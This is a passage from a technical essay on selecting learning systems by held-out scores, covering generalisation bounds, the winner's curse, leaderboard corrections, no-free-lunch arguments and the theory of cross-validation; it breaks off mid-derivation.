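# Selecting learning systems by their predictions on held-out data: when it yields generalisation

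## Held-out scores and the argument for selecting on them

A learning system takes examples and produces a rule for predicting further ones. It might use labelled photographs to produce a function that labels new photographs, or a hospital's past records to produce a function that estimates a patient's risk from their measurements. Someone usually has to choose between several such systems, or between many settings of one system. The standard method is to set part of the data aside before any fitting starts, score every candidate by how well it predicts these held-out cases, and keep the one with the best score. A candidate may be a finished model, a setting, or a whole procedure for building models. Machine learning relies on this method so heavily that *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) describes the field as depending on "one simple trick", which is to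 split the data into a part for training and a part for testing.

The argument for selecting on held-out scores is that a system that predicts cases it has not seen must have learned something about the process that produced them. This is often right, but it depends on conditions, some of which people break without noticing.

### Training error and expected error

Let f be a fitted model, x the information it receives about a case, and y the true answer. A loss ℓ(f(x), y) is a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. For quantities the usual choice is squared error, (y − f(x))²; for labels it is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The training error is the average loss over the n cases that went into fitting:

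R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The expected error is the average loss of the same fixed model on new cases:

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

Here (X, Y) is a new case drawn at random from a stated source. The goal of selection is to make R(f) small. We cannot compute R(f) exactly because we don't have the whole source, but we can estimate it by averaging the loss over held-out cases. Generalisation means that R(f) is low when new cases come from the same source as the training data.

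Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, link the two errors by an identity they call tautological, which is that expected error equals training error plus the gap between them. The identity is useful because a model can go wrong in either term. Underfitting means missing regularities that the training data could have revealed, and it normally leaves the training error high. Overfitting means fitting features peculiar to the training cases at the cost of predictions on new ones, which produces a low training error and a large gap. Since a held-out score estimates the sum, both faults worsen a candidate's score.

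### A worked example

Suppose the cases are single numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and variance 1. The system takes ten of them, computes their average x̄, and predicts that the next number will be c times x̄. Each value of c is a candidate. The prediction is always zero when c = 0, and when c = 1 it is the sample average, which varies by chance from sample to sample.

The error on a new draw has three parts. The draw itself scatters around 0.5 with variance 1, and no predictor can do anything about that. Shrinking the average pulls the prediction away from 0.5 by 0.5(1 − c), which contributes 0.25(1 − c)² to the squared error. And x̄ varies from sample to sample with variance 1/10, which contributes c²/10. Averaged over training samples as well as new draws, the expected squared error is therefore

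1 + 0.25(1 − c)² + c²/10

Excluding the unavoidable 1, this is 0.25 at c = 0 and 0.10 at c = 1. The minimum is 0.071, at c = 0.71.

For any ten draws, training error equals the mean squared deviation of the draws from their average x̄, plus (1 − c)²x̄². Only the second term depends on c, and it is zero at c = 1, so training error is always lowest there (unless x̄ is exactly zero, when all values of c tie). On average, training error is 0.9 + 0.35(1 − c)², which is exactly 0.2c below the expected error.

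| c | Training error | Gap | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 0.00 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 1.09 |
| 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.14 | 1.07 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 1.10 |

The candidate that ignores the data has a high training error but no gap between that error and its error on fresh draws, while the candidate that follows the data most closely has the lowest training error and the largest gap. Lei (2025) explains in *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability* that the gap arises because noise in the training data enters twice, first when the model is fitted and again when it is scored on the same cases. The statistician Bradley Efron named this gap "optimism". Fresh draws have the same underlying mean of 0.5 as the training sample but do not share its noise, so a score on them does not have this bias.

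The value 0.71 is best on average over training samples, but in any particular sample the best c is 0.5/x̄. If the ten draws average 0.9, the best c is 0.56; if they average 0.4, it is 1.25, and even c = 1 is too small. With enough held-out draws, we could find the best c for the sample at hand.

A similar method needs no extra draws. Stone (1974) includes this predictor among the examples in *Cross-Validatory Choice and Assessment of Statistical Predictions*. His method omits each draw in turn, predicts it as c times the average of the others, and picks the c with the smallest total squared error. This gives c = (t² − 1)/(t² + 1/(n − 1)), where t = √n·x̄/s and s is the sample's standard deviation. For ten draws with an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, c is 0.57. If c is not allowed to be negative, it is zero for a sample whose average is small relative to its noise (t² below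 1).

The argument also applies to larger models. Hardt and Recht report four versions of an image-recognition network with about 1.65 million parameters, trained on 50,000 pictures from the CIFAR-10 collection. The versions differ in which of two common safeguards against overfitting their training included. All four reach 100% accuracy on the training pictures, so training error cannot rank them. Their accuracy on held-out pictures ranges from 85.75% to 89.31%.

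A more extreme experiment in the same book replaces the training labels with random ones. The training loss still falls to zero, but the error on new pictures is 90%, the rate expected from guessing among ten classes.

Hardt and Recht say that very large models can fit every training case and still predict new ones well, and that larger models often predict better. They say that practice therefore bears little resemblance to the textbook picture, in which expected error falls and then rises as models get more complex, with underfitting before the lowest point and overfitting after it. A perfect fit to the training data does not by itself mean overfitting, and counting parameters is a poor substitute for testing models on held-out cases.

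### Validation sets and test sets

Held-out data that has been used to choose a candidate no longer gives an unbiased measure of that candidate's performance. If twenty equally good candidates are scored on the same held-out cases, the luckiest one wins, and its score overstates how well it will do on new cases. Careful practitioners therefore split the data into a training set for fitting, a validation set for choosing among candidates, and a test set for measuring the chosen candidate afterwards. The validation–test gap is how much better the winner does on the validation set than on fresh data.

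In practice, people use these terms more loosely. Kaggle, a company that runs prediction contests, keeps one held-out set for ranking entrants during the contest and another, secret one for the final result. But many public benchmarks have a single held-out file called the "test set", which researchers use for years to choose their methods, so it functions as a validation set. Hardt and Recht note that popular benchmarks are often used for tens of thousands of evaluations.

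### Where the practice came from

Statisticians were the first to use held-out data this way. In 1931 Larson, working on multiple regression in education, split his sample at random to see how much a fitted equation's correlation with the outcome would shrink on the other part. In a passage that Lei quotes, he observed that a regression equation is ordinarily for use on "data other than those from which it was derived". For decades afterwards, statisticians split samples mostly to check predictors they had already built. Stone used splitting to choose the predictor too, and Seymour Geisser developed the same method independently, publishing a general treatment in 1975. *A little more than half a century ago* (2024), a retrospective from Stone's old department, the UCL Department of Statistical Science, also credits him with first defining the version that omits one case at a time, though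 Stone himself credited Mosteller and Tukey with its first clear general statement, in 1968. Stone preferred the word "assessment" to "validation", which he thought had "a ring of excessive confidence about it".

In pattern recognition, testing on held-out data began around 1960, when Woody Bledsoe at Sandia Labs fitted his method to handwritten characters from 40 people and tested it on characters from 10 others. The error was about 60%. The practice spread only in the late 1980s, when the American defence research agency DARPA, tired of promises, adopted what became known as the Common Task Framework: a defined prediction problem, public data for building models, and scoring on unseen data. Hardt and Recht give much of the credit to the DARPA manager Charles Wayne. *Fred Jelinek*, Liberman's (2010) obituary of the speech researcher, ranks Jelinek's part in making competitive evaluation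 the standard paradigm above his technical work. Hardt and Recht include a recollection that researchers who had objected to two tests a year were soon testing themselves every hour.

### The selection argument

The lecture notes *Evaluating Statistical Models* point out that describing how a model fits its training data requires no assumptions beyond correct arithmetic. Any claim about other data requires further assumptions. The argument for selecting on held-out prediction is that, among the candidates tried, the one with the best held-out score will have the lowest expected error in use, or close to it, provided that four premises hold.

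1. Independence: the held-out cases did not influence the candidates.
2. Common source: the held-out cases come from the same source as the cases met in use.
3. Enough data: there are enough held-out cases for the amount of selecting done on them.
4. The right score: the score measures what the user wants, and it rises only through better prediction.

The first three conditions follow *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026), which examines what can be inferred from a benchmark score. Together they are sufficient for reading a score as an estimate of expected error: the evaluation data are independent of the models, they are drawn independently from one distribution, and there are enough of them. None is strictly necessary, and weaker versions sometimes suffice.

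Independence is lost most obviously when held-out cases end up in the training set. It is also lost when a researcher sees the scores, changes the model, and tests again on the same cases. Richard Duda and Peter Hart warned about this in their 1973 textbook, calling it "training on the testing data". Freiesleben and Zezulka consider such dependence damaging but think it does not always invalidate the estimate, which may still hold with wider error bounds. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) gives theoretical sizes for the error. When k models are chosen without reference to the n test cases, their scores are off by an amount on the order of √(log k/n), but a simple strategy that exploits earlier scores can bias them by as much as √(k/n). For 100 models and 10,000 cases, ignoring constants, these errors are about 0.02 and 0.1.

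The premise of a common source is stronger than Freiesleben and Zezulka's condition. Their condition concerns the held-out sample and the distribution it came from, but a user also needs the model to face that same distribution in use. For example, the American standards institute NIST had collected handwritten digits from Census Bureau employees for training and from high-school students for testing. The makers of the MNIST benchmark mixed the two groups before splitting the data again, which gave the training and test sets a common source. A score on MNIST still can't show whether a bank's customers write like either group. Freiesleben and Zezulka add that nobody can directly test the assumption of independent draws from one distribution, so in practice it serves as a guide to collecting data.

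The number of held-out cases needed depends on how close the candidates are. In the worked example, c = 1 is worse than c = 0.71 by 0.029 on average. With 100 held-out draws, the measured difference has a standard error of about 0.03. When a true difference is only as large as its standard error, the worse candidate scores better about one time in six, though in this example choosing it would do little harm.

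The score must be the right one as well as accurately estimated. Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss the scoring rule of the ImageNet photograph-labelling contest, which counted an answer as correct if the true label was among the model's five guesses. Under this rule, a model that guesses "miniature schnauzer", "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan" for a picture of a miniature schnauzer gets full marks, while one that guesses two other breeds of schnauzer, an Irish terrier, a mailbox and a street sign gets none, though all five are plausible guesses for a photograph of a dog on a street. Even with plenty of independent data from the right source, a selector using this rule would be choosing by a somewhat poor standard. The other half of the premise is that the score rises only through better prediction, and gaming can break this condition. Hardt lists gaming among the standing objections to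 benchmarks, along with Goodhart's law, the warning that competitive pressure on a statistical measure tends to spoil it.

Even if all four premises hold, they guarantee only that selection finds the best of the candidates tried. That candidate generalises well only if its score is also good, and the best score may still be low. In the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, researchers submitted 160 models that used survey data on more than 4,200 families to predict outcomes for the children at age fifteen. On a scale where 0 means predicting the average of the training data and 1 means perfect prediction, the best score was 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for school grades and 0.03 for a parent's lay-off.

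### What people conclude from a good score

The most modest conclusion is that the chosen candidate predicts new cases well. This follows directly if the four premises hold and the score is good in absolute terms, because the score estimates expected error.

A good held-out score does not show that a model has avoided memorising, where memorising means getting a training case right only because that case was in the training data. Raschka, in a tutorial on model evaluation, introduces held-out testing by asking how one knows that a model doesn't "simply memorize the data we fed it". A model that did nothing else would fail on new cases. But a held-out score averages over new cases only, and a model that predicts those well may also have stored many training cases. The nearest-neighbour method, for example, stores every training image and labels a new one by the stored images most like it.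 On the 1999 MNIST leaderboard, it had a test error of 5%, or 2.4% with the slant of the digits corrected. Since a model can both store its training data and generalise, the claim that it has not memorised needs separate evidence.

The most ambitious conclusion is that the candidate predicts robustly, meaning that its expected error is also low on sources that differ from the training data in stated ways. Freiesleben and Zezulka treat this as a separate inference, which they call extrapolation. It requires evidence that performance is stable across related problems and distributions, and that scores on one metric are informative about scores on others. For ImageNet, they find that absolute scores drop sharply under even small changes to the images, while the ranking of the models mostly stays the same. The ranking may therefore be enough for picking a model, but the original score is not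 a reliable estimate of how often that model will be wrong on changed images.

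## What choosing the best held-out score guarantees

The selection argument needs enough held-out cases for the amount of selecting done on them. When the list of candidates is complete before anyone sees a held-out score, a short calculation shows how many cases are enough. (It does not cover candidates that someone designs after seeing earlier scores.)

### The guarantee for a fixed list

Suppose we score K fitted models on n held-out cases drawn independently from one source, using a loss between 0 and 1. Let V(f) be model f's average loss on the held-out cases, and R(f) its expected loss on a new case from the same source. If answers are scored only as right or wrong, V(f) is the error rate.

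Start with a single model. Its losses on the held-out cases are n independent numbers between 0 and 1 with mean R(f). Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of such numbers, limits the chance that V(f) misses R(f) by more than a margin ε:

P(|V(f) − R(f)| > ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

K models give K chances of such a miss. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities, a fact known as the union bound. So the probability that any of the K scores misses by more than ε is at most 2K exp(−2nε²). Setting this equal to a small number δ and solving for ε gives

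ε = √(ln(2K/δ)/(2n))

With probability at least 1 − δ, every score is within ε of the expected error it estimates. This also limits how bad the winner can be. The winner's expected error is at most its held-out loss plus ε. Its held-out loss is no higher than that of the truly best candidate, or it would not have won, and the best candidate's held-out loss is at most its expected error plus ε. Therefore

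R(winner) ≤ R(best) + 2ε

The table gives ε in percentage points for 10,000 held-out cases and δ = 0.05, and the number of cases that would make ε equal to 2 points.

| Candidates | ε with 10,000 cases | Cases needed for ε = 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 4,600 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 10,400 |
| 10,000 | 2.5 | 16,100 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.0 | 21,900 |

With 95% probability, the highest-scoring of 100 candidates on 10,000 held-out cases is within 4.1 points of the best candidate, and the highest-scoring of a million is within 5.9.

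The margin ε grows slowly with the number of candidates because large misses are so rare. For a single model scored on 10,000 cases, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance of a miss above 2 points at about 1 in 1,500, and above 3 points at about 1 in 33 million. Raising the margin from 2 to 3 points therefore allows roughly 20,000 times as many candidates. The guarantee becomes useless only when the number of candidates is exponential in some large quantity. For example, a researcher picking the best subset of 1,000 input variables has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates, and ε on 10,000 cases is 19 points.

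The formula does not depend on the size of the models. Hoeffding's inequality uses only the losses, and a model with a billion parameters produces one loss per case, just as a constant prediction does. Each fitted model counts as one candidate because fitting ended before the held-out cases were used. A similar argument for training error has to count every model that fitting could have returned, since the training data determined which one it did return. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) proves that if a method picks the model with the lowest training error from a finite class F, its expected error exceeds the best in the class by at most √(ln|F|/(2n)) on average, where n is now the number of training cases. For a network with 1.65 million parameters of 32 bits each and 50,000 training pictures, like the CIFAR-10 network described earlier,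 this limit is about 19, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

Hoeffding's inequality holds for any losses between 0 and 1, and this generality makes it loose. With 50,000 held-out cases, the size of ImageNet's validation set, it allows about 550 models if every score must be within 1 point of its true value. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* uses exact probabilities for models that are right 75.6% of the time, which allows 257,397 models.

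Sterkenburg and Grünwald also bound the winner's error on average. If n is again the number of held-out cases, the winner's expected error exceeds that of the best candidate by at most √(ln K/(2n)), which is 1.5 points for 100 candidates and 10,000 cases. This is much less than 2ε, partly because it is an average rather than a limit that holds 95% of the time. It also has to cover only the luck in the winner's score. The best candidate was not picked for its score, so good and bad luck in that score cancel out over repetitions.

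### A good winner with a flattering score

Suppose we score 100 models on the same 1,000 cases, and each model has a true accuracy of 80% and makes its mistakes independently of the others. Each score has a standard error of 1.26 points. The highest of 100 independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the best score will be about 83%. Choosing the model with that score does no harm, since all the models are equally good, but anyone who expects it to make 17 mistakes per hundred new cases will underestimate its true error rate of 20%.

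This is the winner's curse, a term from auction theory, where the highest bidder is often the one who overestimated the prize most. The effect is weaker when candidates tend to fail on the same cases, because shared luck raises or lowers all their scores together. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* compares 66 ImageNet models in pairs. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the pictures, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes were independent. If the 100 models in the example were that correlated, the winner's score would be about 2 points too high instead of 3.

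The simplest remedy is to score the winner on a separate test set. Van Hasselt (2013), in *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value*, points out that no unbiased estimator exists for the true value of the best candidate. The winning validation score tends to overstate that value, and the winner's score on the test set tends to understate it, because the winner is sometimes not the best candidate. This hardly matters to someone who is going to use the winner, since they need to know how well the winner itself performs.

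People with a small dataset may not want to reserve a third of it for one final measurement. Nested validation reuses the data instead. The researcher sets aside one part of the data, splits the rest into training and validation sets, fits the candidates on the training set, and chooses a winner by their scores on the validation set. The researcher then scores the winner on the part set aside, and repeats the whole procedure until each part has been set aside once. The average of these final scores is the estimate. Different rounds may produce different winners, so the estimate measures the procedure of fitting and choosing rather than any one model. A common mistake is to choose the winner once using all the data and rotate only the final scoring, so that the estimate again includes the luck that helped the winner get chosen.

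### Correcting leaderboards

A public leaderboard usually has no fresh tasks on which to score the leader again, so Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimate the inflation in the leader's score from the leaderboard's own data. Their program draws a random sample of tasks, smaller than the benchmark and with repeats allowed. It ranks all the models on the sample and records how far the top model's score there exceeds its score on the full benchmark. It averages this excess over 5,000 samples and scales the average down, because the full benchmark is less noisy than a sample. Full-sized samples would make the estimate too low, because small accidental gaps between near-equal models would count as real differences.

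Xu and colleagues applied this correction to SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks, which had 173 entries at the time. Two entries shared the lead at 79.2%, which the correction lowers to 78.3%. The top score rose 13 times during 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than the 0.9-point correction. Xu and colleagues place 13 entries in a leading group whose order can't be determined from the data. Across 14 benchmarks, the correction to the leader's score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points.

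They tested the correction by ranking models on half of each benchmark's tasks and rescoring them on the other half. The average error in the leader's score was 2.38 points without the correction and 0.73 with it. The correction assumes that the tasks are independent draws from one source, and it removes only the chance error that comes from which tasks a benchmark includes. Private benchmarks have this error as well as public ones. Tuning a model to the benchmark is a separate problem that the correction does not address.

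The same curse arises when the candidates are prompts for a single language model. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used two automatic tuners to search for good prompts for eleven open-weight models, on mathematics and law questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. They froze each shortlist of prompts and scored it on separate questions. Their method, SIREN, splits those questions in half ten times. Each time, it uses one half to weight the prompts and the other to score the weighted mixture. Compared with a reference value, the top prompt's score was too high by 1.0 to 3.1 points on average, depending on the subject and the tuner, while SIREN's estimate was within 0.2 points.

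Those figures overstate the curse because their reference value is the performance of SIREN's weighted mixture. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that differences between reporting rules can account for part of the gap. At the setting they used, a prompt that scores 40% gets only about 5% more weight than one that scores 35%, so the mixture is close to a plain average of the shortlist, and a well-chosen prompt should beat it. One of their baselines gives a better comparison. It picks a single winner on half of the questions and scores it on the other half, again over repeated splits. The top prompt's reported score exceeds that baseline by 0.7 to 0.9 points for both subjects and both tuners. This gap may still slightly overstate the curse, since choosing on half the questions yields somewhat worse prompts.

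### Where good candidates come from

The guarantee compares the winner only with the other candidates. If all 100 classifiers guess at random, so does the winner, and its score on a large held-out set will be close to chance. The best of the 160 submissions to the Fragile Families Challenge also predicted poorly.

Going from 100 candidates to a million raises the margin 2ε from 4.1 to 5.9 points on 10,000 cases, so the guarantee improves if the longer list contains a candidate more than about 1.8 points better than the best of the original 100. Someone has to put that candidate on the list, and their reasons for thinking it might work come from outside the selection. The best-known objection to learning theory starts from this point.

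### The no-free-lunch objection

David Wolpert argued in the 1990s that "all learning algorithms are equivalent" on average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald illustrate the argument with bowls of oatmeal. Three yes-or-no features (hot or cold, bright or dull, smelly or not) make eight kinds of bowl. Someone has tasted six kinds and must predict whether each of the other two is tasty. There are four possible combinations of answers, and any prediction is right about both bowls in one of them, about one bowl in two, and about neither in one. Averaged over the four, every method of prediction has an error of one half.

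The No Free Lunch theorems also apply to methods that select on held-out data. Wolpert's later paper *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) describes two hypothetical scientists who choose from the same fixed list of algorithms. Each scientist's way of choosing amounts to a learning algorithm, so the theorems give no prior reason to prefer one scientist's conclusion to the other's. One could use cross-validation, which scores candidates on held-out parts of the data in rotation, and the other could use "anti-cross-validation", which picks the candidate with the worst score. In Wolpert's view, neither method has more formal justification than the other.

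The argument rests on three premises.

1. A learning method is a rule that takes data and nothing else, and returns predictions.
2. What counts is the error on cases that were not in the training data.
3. Every possible way of labelling those cases gets equal weight.

Zhu and Rohwer (1996), in *No Free Lunch for Cross-Validation*, used numerical examples to try to show that the conclusion matters in practice for cross-validation, which they described as "widely regarded as defying this general rule". They used cross-validation to choose between a sensible estimator of the mean of a normal population and a badly biased one. Goutte (1997), in *Note on Free Lunches and Cross-Validation*, replied that cross-validation can give the expected answer on such simple examples when people apply it more strictly.

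Rivals and Personnaz (1999), in *On Cross-Validation for Model Selection*, thought Goutte's example proved little. It offers a choice between the average and the maximum of 16 draws, whose expected squared errors on a new draw are 1.06 and 4.41, and any reasonable method would choose the average. For a harder problem, they simulated data with no trend and used leave-one-out cross-validation to choose between a constant and a straight line. It wrongly chose the line in 19.7% of samples with 10 cases and 15.8% of samples with 1,000, while a statistical test set to a 5% risk of this error made it 5% of the time. This weakness matters to someone who wants to know whether there is a trend, but it does little damage to prediction. With 1,000 cases, the line's expected squared error is 1.002 times the noise variance, and the constant's is 1.001 times. The guarantee concerns expected error, so a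 selector can meet it while often picking the wrong one of two models that predict almost equally well.

Goutte's reply rebuts an example but doesn't challenge the theorem. Sterkenburg and Grünwald examine the theorem's premises. Equal weighting is the easiest to attack, because it amounts to assuming that past observations have no bearing on future ones. They quote a 1995 paper by Rao and colleagues, who called this "the definition of a uniformly random universe, in which learning is impossible". Von Luxburg and Schölkopf similarly conclude in *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) that learning is possible only if such artificial cases are excluded.

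Wolpert replied that other weightings are possible, but that as many of them favour one algorithm as favour its rival, so anyone who claims a formal justification for an algorithm must first show that the true weighting favours it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think this puts the burden of proof in the wrong place. They argue that averaging over weightings is another uniform assumption, one level up, and that Wolpert gives no good reason for it. They also doubt that it makes sense to speak of a true probability distribution over ways the world might be. They seem right about the burden of proof, because a theorem about a world without regularities is not evidence that our world lacks them.

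The second premise often gives defenders of selection little help, because the error the guarantee covers is almost identical to the error Wolpert counts. The guarantee covers all new cases, including any that repeat a training case, while Wolpert counts only unseen ones. With 40 yes-or-no features, every combination equally likely, and up to a million training cases, the two errors differ by less than about one in a million.

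The guarantee and the theorem can both hold for practically the same quantity because the guarantee only compares the chosen candidate with the others on the list. Under equal weighting, the best and worst candidates both have an expected error near one half, so choosing the best gains almost nothing. With 100 candidates and 10,000 held-out cases, picking the worst score can give a lower expected error than picking the best score only if the best and worst candidates are less than about 3 percentage points apart. This is because the candidate with the best score is on average within 1.5 points of the best candidate, and the same argument in reverse shows that the one with the worst score is on average within 1.5 points of the worst.

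Sterkenburg and Grünwald direct their main reply at the first premise. They argue that cross-validation takes two inputs, the data and a list of candidates, and can reasonably be expected to do about as well as the list allows. It is guaranteed to do so, and nobody has produced a comparable guarantee for anti-cross-validation. The theorem still supports a weaker claim, that any method using data alone will fail in some situations where another method would succeed. Selection from one particular list is such a method, so it works only where the list suits the problem.

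They concede that this doesn't justify the choice of list or the assumption that the cases are independent draws from one source. Defending either takes more inductive reasoning, which has its own assumptions, and defending those soon leads beyond machine learning to Hume's question of why past experience should be any guide to the future.

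## Cross-validation: what it estimates and when it picks the better model

A single validation set wastes data, because each case is used either to fit models or to score them. Cross-validation uses every case for both, but never scores a model on cases used to fit it. The K-fold version has five steps.

1. Shuffle the n cases and divide them into K equal folds.
2. Set one fold aside, run every candidate procedure on the remaining folds, and record each resulting model's loss on every case in the fold.
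3. Repeat step 2 for each of the other folds, so that every case has one recorded loss per candidate.
4. Average each candidate's n losses and choose the candidate with the lowest average.
5. Run the chosen procedure on all n cases to get the model for use.

Most people use five or ten folds. Leave-one-out cross-validation, the version in Stone's 1974 paper, uses one fold for each of the n cases, so it normally requires n fits per candidate. Some procedures need only one fit. If a procedure predicts the average of its training cases, for example, each leave-one-out error is n/(n − 1) times that case's distance from the overall average.

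### What the score estimates

Cross-validation compares procedures for building models, not finished models. Five-fold cross-validation scores five models per procedure, and the user ends up with a sixth that nobody has scored. According to Lei, the expected score equals the procedure's average error over possible training sets of n(1 − 1/K) cases.

The earlier example of ten draws from a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and variance 1 shows the size of the difference. The average of m draws predicts a new draw with an expected squared error of 1 + 1/m, so the average of all ten has an expected error of 1.10. Leave-one-out estimates this error as 1.111 on average and five-fold as 1.125, because they use averages of nine and eight draws respectively. For simple models, this bias soon becomes negligible as n grows. It can persist when the number of parameters grows with n, in which case using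 more folds reduces it.

The score may also contain almost no information about the error of the particular model that was fitted. Suppose the ten draws average 1.1. The expected error of the fitted model is then 1 + (1.1 − 0.5)² = 1.36, well above the usual 1.10. But the leave-one-out score depends only on how the draws scatter around their own average. For normal data, that scatter is independent of the average, so the score has the same distribution whether the average is close to the true mean or far from it.

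Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, prove that for linear regression fitted by least squares, with normal noise of constant variance, the cross-validation score is independent of the fitted model's true error once the inputs are fixed. Adding any linear function of the inputs to the answers shifts the fitted line by the same function and leaves every held-out error unchanged, so the score depends only on the residuals, the distances between the answers and the fitted line. The true error depends only on the fitted coefficients, which, by a classical result, are independent of the residuals for fixed inputs. A researcher could therefore replace all the answers with fresh ones for the same inputs, cross-validate on those, and learn just as much about the original model's error.

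They also show that the choice of inputs contributes little to the variation in a model's error. If the number of cases and the number of variables grow in proportion, the correlation between the cross-validation score and the fitted model's true error goes to zero. The proof covers only least squares, although other researchers have seen the same weak correlation elsewhere. The result also applies to a single split if the researcher refits the model on all the data afterwards. The average error may be enough for someone comparing procedures, but a hospital about to use one fitted model needs to know that model's own error, which requires a test set that played no part in the final fit.

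The uncertainty of the score is also hard to measure. The obvious standard error is the standard deviation of the n losses divided by √n, but this assumes that the losses are independent, and each case helps to train the models that predict the others. Bates and colleagues simulated a classification problem with 90 cases and 1,000 variables, of which only four mattered. Intervals meant to miss the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time, and needed to be about 1.6 times wider. Bengio and Grandvalet had proved in 2004 that a single run of cross-validation cannot give an unbiased estimate of the score's variance. Bates and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure on many subsamples to estimate how far its scores fall from the true error. This gives intervals with roughly the intended coverage but takes much more computation.

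### Why stability makes the score reliable

The Hoeffding argument for a validation set does not apply to cross-validation, because the losses depend on one another. In 2002, Bousquet and Elisseeff offered a substitute based on the stability of the learning procedure. A procedure is stable if removing one training case barely changes its losses on new cases.

Let the losses lie between 0 and 1, and let ε be the average absolute change in the loss on a new case when we remove one case from the training set. In Lei's version of their theorem, the leave-one-out score R̂ and the expected error R of the model fitted to all n cases satisfy

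E[(R̂ − R)²] ≤ 1/n + 6ε

The proof relies on swapping a held-out case with a new one, which changes no averages because both come from the same source. After the swap, the quantities being compared come from training sets that differ by only about one case, so stability limits how much the quantities can differ.

The nearest-neighbour method satisfies this condition. Removing one of its n stored cases can change the prediction for a new case only if the removed case was the nearest, which happens with probability 1/n. So ε is at most 1/n and the bound is 7/n. With 10,000 cases, the leave-one-out score is typically within 2.6 percentage points of the true error rate. A procedure can therefore store its whole training set and still have a reliable cross-validation score.

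The theorem is compatible with the result about unlucky samples. If a procedure is stable enough, the models it builds from different samples have nearly the same expected error, so a good estimate of their average error is close to each model's error. Cross-validation still can't detect which samples were slightly unlucky.

A bound that holds with high probability, like the one for a fixed list of models, requires a stricter kind of stability. Suppose replacing one training case never changes the loss on any case by more than ε. Replacing one case then moves the leave-one-out score by at most 1/n + ε, and the probability that the score misses the procedure's average error (at n − 1 cases) by t or more is at most

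2 exp(−2t²/(n(1/n + ε)²))

With ε = 1/n and 10,000 cases, the score is within 2.7 points of its target with 95% probability. A separate validation set of 10,000 cases gives a margin of 1.4 points. The bound becomes useless if ε shrinks no faster than 1/√n. It doesn't apply to the nearest-neighbour method, because one stored case can reverse the prediction for a case right next to it.

### No best number of folds

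Nachum, Urbanke and Weinberger (2025), in *The Structure of Cross-Validation Error*, split the mean squared error of the cross-validation score into parts. One part, a form of stability, is how far the average expected error of the K fold models lies from that of the final model. Another is the covariance between the scores of different folds. The remaining terms include the noise from having only n cases and corrections that are small if the procedure's error varies little from sample to sample.

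More folds help with stability. Suppose a procedure must recover 95 unknown coefficients from 100 exact equations, in arithmetic modulo a large prime. Any 99 of the equations almost certainly determine the answer, so leave-one-out correctly gives an error near zero. Five-fold cross-validation trains on only 80 equations, so the procedure has to guess among the solutions that fit. Nearly every prediction is then wrong, and the estimated error is close to 100%, even though the procedure works perfectly on the full data.

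Covariance can favour fewer folds. One example is the rule that predicts whichever label is more common in the training data, applied to 100 cases whose labels are fair coin flips. Its true error is always 50%. If the sample contains exactly 50 of each label, which happens 8% of the time, removing any case leaves its label in the minority. The rule then mispredicts every held-out case, so the leave-one-out estimate is 100%. By a formula that Nachum and colleagues derive for this rule, the typical (root mean square) error of the leave-one-out estimate is 15 percentage points. With five folds it is about 7 points, and with 100 fresh test cases it would be 5. For large samples, three folds minimise the covariance.

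This rule leads to a general limit. If every case has the same input and the label is a coin flip, any procedure that minimises training error has to predict the majority label. So for every such procedure there is a source of data on which the mean squared error of K-fold cross-validation is at least of order √K/n, whereas scoring on n fresh cases gives an error of order 1/n. Nachum and colleagues also construct procedures for which the error is of order K/n, no better than scoring a single fold of n/K cases. These are worst cases, and the procedure behind the K/n result is deliberately odd, but they rule out recommending one K for all problems. They also show a weakness in older theory. For the majority rule, bounds based on how often a prediction changes get worse as the folds become fewer and larger, while the actual error of the cross-validation score shrinks.

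### Predicting well and identifying the true model

Selecting the better model doesn't require accurate scores, because an error that affects every candidate's score equally doesn't change the winner. In *Model Selection Techniques*, Ding, Tarokh and Yang (2018) distinguish selection for prediction from selection for inference, which aims to identify the best model for scientific understanding. They say that for prediction it is fine if the winner is "simply the lucky winner among a few close competitors", but that a scientist who interpreted that winner as a description of nature could be badly misled.

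Each aim has its own standard of success as the sample grows. A selection rule is consistent if its probability of choosing the best model goes to one. It is asymptotically efficient if the excess error of the model it chooses, meaning the error beyond that of a perfect predictor, approaches the smallest excess error among the candidates.

The true model may not predict best, even when it is one of the candidates. Ding and colleagues simulated a time series in which each value depends on the previous ten. The model with ten lags predicted best with 2,000 or 3,000 observations, but smaller models did better with 100 or 500, because the noise in estimating ten coefficients added more prediction error than leaving some of them out.

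### Zero or the average

An example in Lei's article shows how far the two aims can diverge. The data are drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Model A always predicts 0, the true mean, while model B predicts the average of its training cases. B's prediction converges to 0 as the sample grows, but it is slightly worse than A's at every sample size.

Take one split, and write a for the average of the training cases and b for the average of the held-out cases. B's held-out loss minus A's is

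a² − 2ab

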